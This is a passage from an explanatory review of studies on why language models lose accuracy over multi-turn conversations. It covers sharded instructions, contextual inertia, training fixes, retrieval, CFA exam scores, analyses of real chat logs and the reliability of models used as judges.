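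The length of the answers is better evidence that models build on their old attempts. In three of the four tasks where Laban and colleagues measured length, the first attempt in SHARDED was about as long as an answer in FULL, but later attempts grew longer. Even the correct Python programs in SHARDED were 27% longer than those in FULL. One would expect this if a model adds to its earlier program instead of starting again with all the requirements.

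### Misunderstood users or too much trust in old answers?

Liu and colleagues consider early guesses reasonable, because developers train models to be helpful and users don't want endless questions. They think the failure occurs when a model misjudges what the user's next message means. For example, if a user responds to "3 hours" by mentioning that snowballs melt, the answer needs to change, but the model may take the lack of a complaint as approval.

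They express this as

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C),

where C is the conversation, R is a response and the sum runs over every intention I that the user might have. P(I | C) describes how the model infers the intention, and P(R | I) how it carries out a request once the intention is clear. Liu and colleagues argue that only the inference gets worse in conversation.

One remedy uses a second model, the mediator, to rewrite the conversation as one complete request for the tested model. Another model derived the mediator's rules from failed conversations and their successful single-message versions, using five examples per task. The mediator raised GPT-5.2's SHARDED score from 48.5% to 72.6%, GPT-4o-mini's from 53.6% to 73.9%, and that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2 from 60.8% to 81.9%. These gains closed about 60% of the gap between the SHARDED and FULL scores. Simple summaries and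 a tool that stores facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score by only one to three points.

The mediator clarifies the user's intention, but it also removes the tested model's earlier replies, and one of its rules, as printed by Liu and colleagues, is to use only what the user said. We would therefore also expect the gains if the problem were instead that models rely too much on their own answers.

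Liu and colleagues also make the stronger claim that conversations leave out information about the user's intention and that better training alone can't make up for this. The CONCAT results count against this claim, because models do nearly as well with the user's pieces as with the original instruction. Very little information can therefore be missing by the last turn of SHARDED.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, attribute more of the failures to the model's earlier replies. They use "contextual inertia" for a model's tendency to continue its previous reasoning whether or not it was right. They collected conversations that ended in a wrong answer, on problems the model usually solved when it got all the information at once. GPT-4o classified the cause of each failure, tracing 70–90% to wrong or misleading earlier replies and the rest to new mistakes in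 the last turn.

These percentages depend on GPT-4o's judgment. Early replies in such conversations often contain a wrong assumption because facts are missing, so a judge looking for an earlier error will usually find one. To show that the error caused the failure, Xingwu Chen and colleagues would have had to replace that reply and see whether the final answer changed.

Another of their experiments helps separate the two explanations. The user begins with a complete maths problem in which some values are wrong, then corrects them one at a time, so the model doesn't have to guess whether the user is satisfied. Qwen2.5-7B still answered only 66.9% of these problems correctly, about the same as when the user gradually added missing facts (63.8%). Its accuracy with all the correct facts in one message works out to about 88%. This result fits contextual inertia well and is hard to explain by misunderstood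 intentions. But the experiment covered only maths and small models (3 to 7 billion parameters), so larger models may fail for other reasons.

### Training on the model's own single-turn answers

If a model can solve a problem from one message, its own single-message behaviour can serve as a training target. Xingwu Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning with two rewards for the final answer: one for being right, and a smaller one for being probable according to the original model when it was given all the information at once. Training on maths conversations raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 63.8% to 85.7% when the user added facts and from 66.9% to 82.2% when the user corrected them. Its score on programming conversations rose less, from 31.2% to 35.0%.

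Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models in two steps. They first gave a model example conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for a missing fact, then answers correctly at the end. They then ran two copies of the model on the same problem. The teacher copy kept its original weights and saw all the pieces in one message. The student copy received them turn by turn and wrote its own replies along the way. Training then brought the student's probabilities for each word of the final answer closer to the teacher's.

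They measured success by the share of the original gap that the training closed:

recovery = (new SHARDED − old SHARDED) / (old CONCAT − old SHARDED).

| Model | CONCAT before | SHARDED before | SHARDED after | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% | 82% |
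| Phi-4, 14B | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% | 75% |

With this improvement, the smallest model's CONCAT score fell from 60.2% to 52.6%. The other four models lost at most 4.4 points with a single message.

Learning to wait from the example conversations raised Llama-3.1-8B's SHARDED score from 44.7% to 55.6%. Training with a teacher then raised it to 71.7%, but only to 60.0% when the earlier replies came from a fixed collection instead of the student itself. A model therefore seems to benefit from practising how to reach a right answer after its own replies, as well as from learning when not to guess.

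Training could thus remove most of the loss in these models, and most of that loss was not due to a lack of ability. The evidence comes from about 100 maths problems and models of at most 14 billion parameters. The method also worked on database queries and software commands after a short extra round of training on each. Phi-4's SHARDED score on database queries rose from 38.5% to 82.2%.

### When the model has to look up the facts

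Many assistants search a collection of documents before they answer. In a conversation, this adds another way to fail, because an incomplete or reworded request may retrieve the wrong documents. Handa and Azad (2026) studied this in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, using 750 questions that require facts from several documents. For example, a question might be about a television series created by the voice actor of a certain character, so the system first has to identify the actor.

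The researchers split the questions into pieces and tested ten models with seven search methods and with no search. The search methods ran again at every turn, using either the latest message or all the user's messages so far. In total, the researchers simulated 1.5 million conversations and scored the answers by F1.

The average score in SHARDED was 11.7% lower than in FULL when the search query contained all the user's messages, and 16.3% lower when it contained only the latest one. With all the messages in the query, aptitude fell by only 1.9 points, while unreliability rose by 47%, from 13.4 to 19.7 points. The pattern resembles the one Laban and colleagues found, but the losses are much smaller, perhaps partly because the model has to give a short fact rather than write and repeatedly revise a program or a database query.

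Handa and Azad used CONCAT to divide the loss into two parts:

FULL − SHARDED = (FULL − CONCAT) + (CONCAT − SHARDED).

The first difference is the effect of rewording the question as a list of pieces, and the second is the effect of spreading those pieces over turns. The table gives both in F1 points for searches that used all the user's messages. A negative number means the score improved.

| Search method | FULL score | Lost through rewording | Lost through turns | Total loss |
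|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words | 36.5 | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| Dense, which compares meanings | 45.4 | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| HippoRAG2, which uses a graph of facts | 50.6 | 7.1 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| HippoRAG, which first extracts names | 45.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| ToG-2, which first extracts names | 44.4 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| No search | 23.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Averaged over all seven search methods, rewording lowered the score by 5.8 points, and spreading the pieces over turns recovered 0.6. Laban and colleagues found almost the reverse, with rewording explaining little of the loss. Much of this difference comes from the search itself. BM25 found 45.6% of the relevant documents with the original question but only 18.6% with the list of pieces. Methods that first have a language model extract names or keywords were much less sensitive to the wording.

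In SHARDED, a system can search and answer several times, and only its best answer counts, so the gain from using several turns doesn't mean that conversation helps models reason. Without search, spreading the information over several turns lowered the score by 1.5 points.

Handa and Azad also conclude that models fail to combine evidence from different turns. When both versions of a question led to all the relevant documents, SHARDED still scored 11.6 points lower. But their description of the system suggests that the model may no longer have had the evidence. At each turn, it receives the earlier messages and only the documents from the latest search, so a document from an earlier turn may be missing from the prompt when the model needs it. Telling these explanations apart would require keeping all the retrieved documents in the prompt until the last answer.

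Some models lost far fewer points than others between FULL and SHARDED. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest in both but still lost 5.4 points on average. Gemma-4-31B ranked fifth of ten in FULL and lost only 0.7 points, although its unreliability nearly doubled.

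## What professional exams and chat logs show

A controlled experiment can isolate the effect of a question format because the tester changes nothing else. Professional exams and chat logs lack that control, but some exams contain both separate and grouped questions written by specialists for human candidates, and chat logs show how often people's real requests depend on what came before.

### Two levels of one exam

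The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) programme, a qualification for investment professionals, has exams at three levels. A Level I exam has 180 separate multiple-choice questions. A Level II exam has 88, in 22 sets of four. Each set begins with a case, which often includes tables and might describe an analyst's dealings with clients. Questions at both levels have three options.

In *Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?*, Callanan, Mbakwe and colleagues (2023) gave mock CFA exams to ChatGPT and GPT-4. ChatGPT scored 58.8% on Level I and 46.6% on Level II, and GPT-4 scored 73.2% and 57.4%. The CFA Institute doesn't publish its pass marks, so they used candidates' online reports to estimate them at 70% overall for Level I and 60% for Level II, with lower minimums for each topic. They concluded that ChatGPT would probably fail both levels, and that GPT-4 had a decent chance of passing both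 if the prompt included solved examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

By December 2025, the leading models passed comfortably. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, tested six reasoning models on 980 mock questions, using the same pass marks for the first two levels, and all six passed all three levels. GPT-5 had the highest Level II score, 94.3%, and Gemini 3.0 Pro the highest Level I score, 97.6%. (The abstract attaches the 97.6% to Level II, but the results table lists it under Level I.)

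*Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a larger set of official mock exams, with 900 Level I and 440 Level II questions. The table gives scores from all three studies for prompts without solved examples or reference material.

| Study | Model | Level I | Level II | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callanan and colleagues | ChatGPT | 58.8% | 46.6% | 12.2 points |
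| Callanan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 73.2% | 57.4% | 15.8 points |
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 78.6% | 59.6% | 19.0 points |
| Yao and colleagues | o3-mini | 87.6% | 79.8% | 7.8 points |
| Yao and colleagues | o1 | 94.8% | 89.3% | 5.5 points |
| Patel and colleagues | GPT-4o | 80.0% | 71.6% | 8.4 points |
| Patel and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 90.9% | 85.2% | 5.7 points |
| Patel and colleagues | Grok 4 | 94.8% | 85.2% | 9.6 points |
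| Patel and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 | 94.6% | 89.8% | 4.8 points |
| Patel and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.7% | 92.6% | 3.1 points |
| Patel and colleagues | GPT-5 | 96.1% | 94.3% | 1.8 points |
| Patel and colleagues | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.6% | 93.2% | 4.4 points |

Every model did worse on Level II, though the gap was mostly smaller for stronger models. GPT-5's gap could easily be due to chance. The standard error of that gap would be about 1.9 points if all the questions were independent, and it is probably larger because each case has four questions. GPT-5 leads Gemini 3.0 Pro on Level II by two questions out of 176.

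### Why the gap doesn't measure the effect of a shared case

Callanan and colleagues gave the models each Level II question separately, preceded by its case. Patel and colleagues also sent one question at a time with its case. This is asking alone, as in the ferry example, so neighbouring questions could not give hints or cause confusion, and earlier mistakes could not carry over.

The case might make a question harder, but the levels also differ in many other ways. In the exams that Patel and colleagues used, the average prompt had 152 tokens at Level I and 1,111 at Level II. The share of questions that needed a calculation rose from 22% to 41%, and the average number of tables rose from 0.18 to 1.30. Level II also covers each subject in more depth. Callanan and colleagues named length, specialised content, calculations and tables as possible reasons for the lower scores in 2023.

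For the newer models, length and arithmetic seem to matter less than content. The Level II prompts on quantitative methods averaged 1,197 tokens, and half of the questions needed a calculation. The ethics prompts were about as long, at 1,162 tokens, and had no calculations or tables. With step-by-step prompts, the six reasoning models made no mistakes on the 12 quantitative questions but got 28% of their ethics answers wrong (41 of 144). On Level I ethics they got 11% wrong.

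In one ethics case, an analyst and his supervisor build an investment model in their own time. They offer it to their employer, who doesn't need it, then sell it to another firm and disclose the sale. GPT-5 decided that both had broken the rules because they lacked prior written consent, but the official answer is that neither had. A candidate has to know how the profession applies its rules as well as understand the case. The evidence is limited, however, because 24 ethics questions in sets of four cover only six cases.

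Yao and colleagues tested the role of knowledge more directly by adding excerpts from the official curriculum to the prompt. The gap between the levels shrank from 7.8 to 4.0 points for o3-mini and from 5.5 to 3.4 for o1, so missing knowledge probably explains part of it. GPT-4o's gap stayed at 19 points.

Level III's multiple-choice questions also come four to a case, as on Level II, but GPT-5 scored 73.5% on them, 21 points below its 94.3% on Level II. The questions differ in source as well as content, because Patel and colleagues took the Level III exams from a commercial publisher rather than the CFA Institute. Whatever the cause, scores can fall much further between two exams with the same format than they fell between separate questions and case questions.

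The gap also depends on the prompt and the exam. Patel and colleagues found that GPT-4o's gap was 8 points when it answered directly and 17 when it reasoned step by step, because reasoning helped much more on Level I. Yao and colleagues found a gap of 19 points on other mock exams. To measure the effect of the case, a tester could ask each question twice, once with the full case and once with only the facts the question needs.

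### How many chat messages depend on earlier ones

Unlike exam writers, chat users don't plan how their messages will depend on each other. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* examined 350 real conversations: 200 from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs, and 150 from ShareLM, which combines chats with several companies' models. The researchers kept conversations of five to ten exchanges, mostly in English, that contained a keyword from a field such as coding, maths, medicine or creative writing.

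GPT-5 sorted the users' messages after the first one into three groups:

- 36.4% were new requests that a model could answer without the conversation, such as how to call a function inside another function in Python.
- 30.5% were follow-ups with concrete feedback, such as a request to redo a code example in another language.
- 33.1% were follow-ups without such feedback, such as "And does George like it too?"

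These shares describe fairly long chats on selected subjects. People who ask one question and leave aren't counted, and a different length limit could change the shares.

The researchers then had four models answer the messages with different amounts of history. GPT-5 compared each answer with one that the same model wrote after seeing the full conversation. The table shows how many models gave answers of comparable quality by the researchers' criterion, which allowed a small gap in win rates.

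| History the model saw | Models with comparable quality |
|---|---|
| The last exchange only | 3 of 4 |
| All the user's messages, with a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 |
| All the user's messages, without the replies | 1 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 |

A model can often do without the full text of its earlier replies, but leaving out their content usually lowers quality somewhat. The effect depends on the type of message. For Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2, removing the replies made little difference on new requests. On follow-ups, the full history won more often, though the version without replies won about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2. Many follow-ups contain enough detail for a model to work from the user's messages alone.

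The replies in this experiment came from the logs, so despite the paper's title, other models had written most of them. In a second version, each model saw its own replies. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B then did better without the replies, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still did better with them. Even this version kept the users' original messages, which responded to another model's replies. The same problem arises when a benchmark's fixed questions follow a model's own answers.

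Earlier replies can also cause errors. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a judge, flagged 14.3% of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 for wrongly carrying something over from an earlier reply. For example, a user asks for a chart made with a different method, and the model keeps a setting from the old one. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and reran the flagged cases, the judge found no such errors. But a model can't carry over a setting from a reply that is no longer there, so this result is less informative than it looks. A better test would count all mistakes, including any new ones caused by the missing replies.

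### Answers without the conversation

In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum removed everything before the last message in 180 conversations and found that 44.7% of answers changed in a way that could affect what the user does. This figure depends heavily on the choice of chats. Half came from a private commercial collection and half from PRISM, a public dataset in which recruited participants talk to various models, sometimes about their values or controversial subjects.

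The collections had 544 and 1,384 eligible conversations, so an equal sample gave the commercial chats too much weight relative to their number. Tannenbaum corrected for this by weighting the results. Without the earlier turns, 68.5% of the answers changed in the commercial chats and 35.4% in PRISM, which gives

0.282 × 68.5% + 0.718 × 35.4% = 44.7%.

The weights match the sizes of two collections, and those sizes have no particular relation to how people use chatbots overall. With different weights, the figure could be anywhere between 35% and 69%. The sample also excludes sensitive medical, legal and financial requests, as well as closing messages such as thanks.

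An answer that changes when the earlier turns are removed is often no worse. The judge model, GPT-5.5, preferred the answer based on the full conversation in 36.2% of cases and the answer to the last message alone in 6.0%, and scored the rest equally. When the model received a short summary of the earlier turns, average quality was almost the same as with the full conversation, but 30.8% of the answers still differed materially. Some of those differences must come from details the summary left out, but others may be due to chance, because the model answered only once in each condition. If two answers to the same full conversation also differed 30% of the time, missing context would account for only about 15 of the 44.7 points.

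In a larger study, *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, Tannenbaum (2026) searched only the users' messages in 670 commercial and 7,463 PRISM conversations for words that signal nine kinds of requirement, such as a budget, a location or a comparison. In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of the PRISM ones, at least one kind appeared in an earlier message but not in the last. In a typical case, a user would name a budget for a laptop and end with "Which is better?"

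A requirement missing from the last message may still apply, or the user may have dropped it or changed the subject. Keyword rules can't distinguish these cases, and they miss requirements that users phrase in other ways. The percentages are therefore a better measure of how often information is spread over a conversation than of how often a model needs it. They also rise with conversation length. Among PRISM chats, the share was 26.3% with two user messages and 71.0% with five or more.

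### What goes wrong in long chats

Neither of Tannenbaum's studies shows how much of the trouble that users have with chatbots comes from the conversation itself. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-MultiTurn*, approached this from the other end, by starting with failures. They read logs from a large Chinese chatbot and identified six ways in which models fail over many turns:

- forgetting a fact that the user mentioned in passing
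- missing some of many accumulated instructions
- using a value that the user has since changed
- picking the wrong items from a description
- acting before the agreed conditions are met
- misunderstanding a reference to something much earlier

To see how many failures these six cover, they sampled 2,000 other conversations with at least four user messages. After removing duplicates and damaged records, they used a language model to help label 1,875 of them by the most serious failure in each. They labelled 1,354 conversations (72.2%) as having a substantial problem. Of these, 643 (47.5%) matched one of the six types. The other 711 mostly involved invented facts, failed tools, cut-off replies, lack of expertise or inappropriate refusals.

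An earlier filter had already selected conversations that were likely to contain problems, so the 72.2% is not the chatbot's failure rate. The 47.5% also depends on that filter, which may have caught some kinds of failure more easily than others. Labelling only the most serious failure distorts the results further, because if a model forgot a constraint and also invented a fact, the label recorded just one of the two.

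A match with one of the six types also doesn't prove that having multiple turns caused the failure. In the most common type, the model missed some of the many instructions that had accumulated, and it might have missed the same ones if they had all come in one message. Ye and colleagues did not rerun the logged requests as single messages. The audit therefore shows only that about half of this chatbot's flagged failures are of the kinds that multi-turn benchmarks test.

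Ye and colleagues wrote 209 artificial conversations of 12 to 76 turns instead of testing models on the logs, because real conversations are hard to reproduce and often mix several causes of failure. In one, the user complains about cat hair on the couch and, 43 turns later, asks for flowers such as lilies, which are poisonous to cats. The best model, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in 41.1% of its responses. This figure is not an estimate of everyday performance, since the researchers chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty.

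The benchmark also helps explain why studies disagree about the value of a model's earlier replies. In an additional test with fixed histories, including the replies helped models remember facts mentioned in passing, but omitting them reduced errors with outdated values, which the replies tend to repeat. These effects could nearly cancel out in an average over both kinds of task.

### Judges that are themselves models

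All these studies of answers and failures used language models as judges, and the agreement figures they report measure different things. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, one of the researchers agreed with GPT-5 on quality in 74 of 80 comparisons. Tannenbaum had GPT-5.5 judge 48 cases again with the answers in a different order, and it reached the same main decision in 91.7% of them. This shows that the judge was consistent, but not that its decisions were correct.

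The result can also depend on what the judge sees, because a judge that reads the full conversation may favour an answer that fits the earlier replies, even when the user would be happy with a fresh start. When GPT-5 judged answers after seeing only the users' messages, those written without the earlier replies often did about as well as those written with them. The comparison between full and reduced histories is therefore less certain than the agreement with one human reader suggests.

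### How benchmark questions compare with real requests

Some chats closely resemble a shared-context question set. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* describes three common patterns based on a reading of 50 conversations, one of which begins with a long text followed by questions about it. In one chat, a user pastes a literary passage and asks about its influences, its possible meanings and its links to Brazilian culture. Each question needs the text but not the previous answer, as in RACE or QuALITY, though most of the questions have no single right answer, whereas those in the benchmarks do.

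Conversational benchmarks also seem to contain a realistic share of messages that make sense alone. In CoQA, 30.5% of the sampled questions didn't need the conversation, compared with 36.4% of the later messages in the chats. But a CoQA question still concerns the same passage as the questions around it, while a new request in a chat may be unrelated to what came before. Experiments that put unrelated problems in one conversation match those requests more closely.

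The benchmarks differ most from real use in their lack of feedback. In almost a third of the later chat messages, users ask the model to change something it wrote, but the ferry set, CoQA and QuALITY contain no such requests. A fixed list of questions can't easily include them, because useful feedback depends on what the model has just written.

Tests that reveal one task piece by piece come closer to real chats, since each message changes what the answer should be, but they add a new fact at every turn. In Tannenbaum's logs, only about a fifth of the follow-up messages introduced a new kind of requirement (19.4% in the commercial chats and 21.2% in PRISM). The true share that added a requirement is probably higher, because the keyword rules cover only nine kinds of requirement and count each once per conversation. But many real follow-ups add no requirement, so the 39% average loss that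 Laban and colleagues measured is a poor estimate of the loss in an ordinary chat.

The logs provide the least evidence about chained questions, in which a later answer uses an earlier result, as in the olympiad problems. The three groups of messages don't separate chained questions from follow-ups such as "Use Python instead", which depend on an earlier reply but don't need any result from it. These studies don't measure how often people build on a number or conclusion that the model gave them, or how often that result was wrong.
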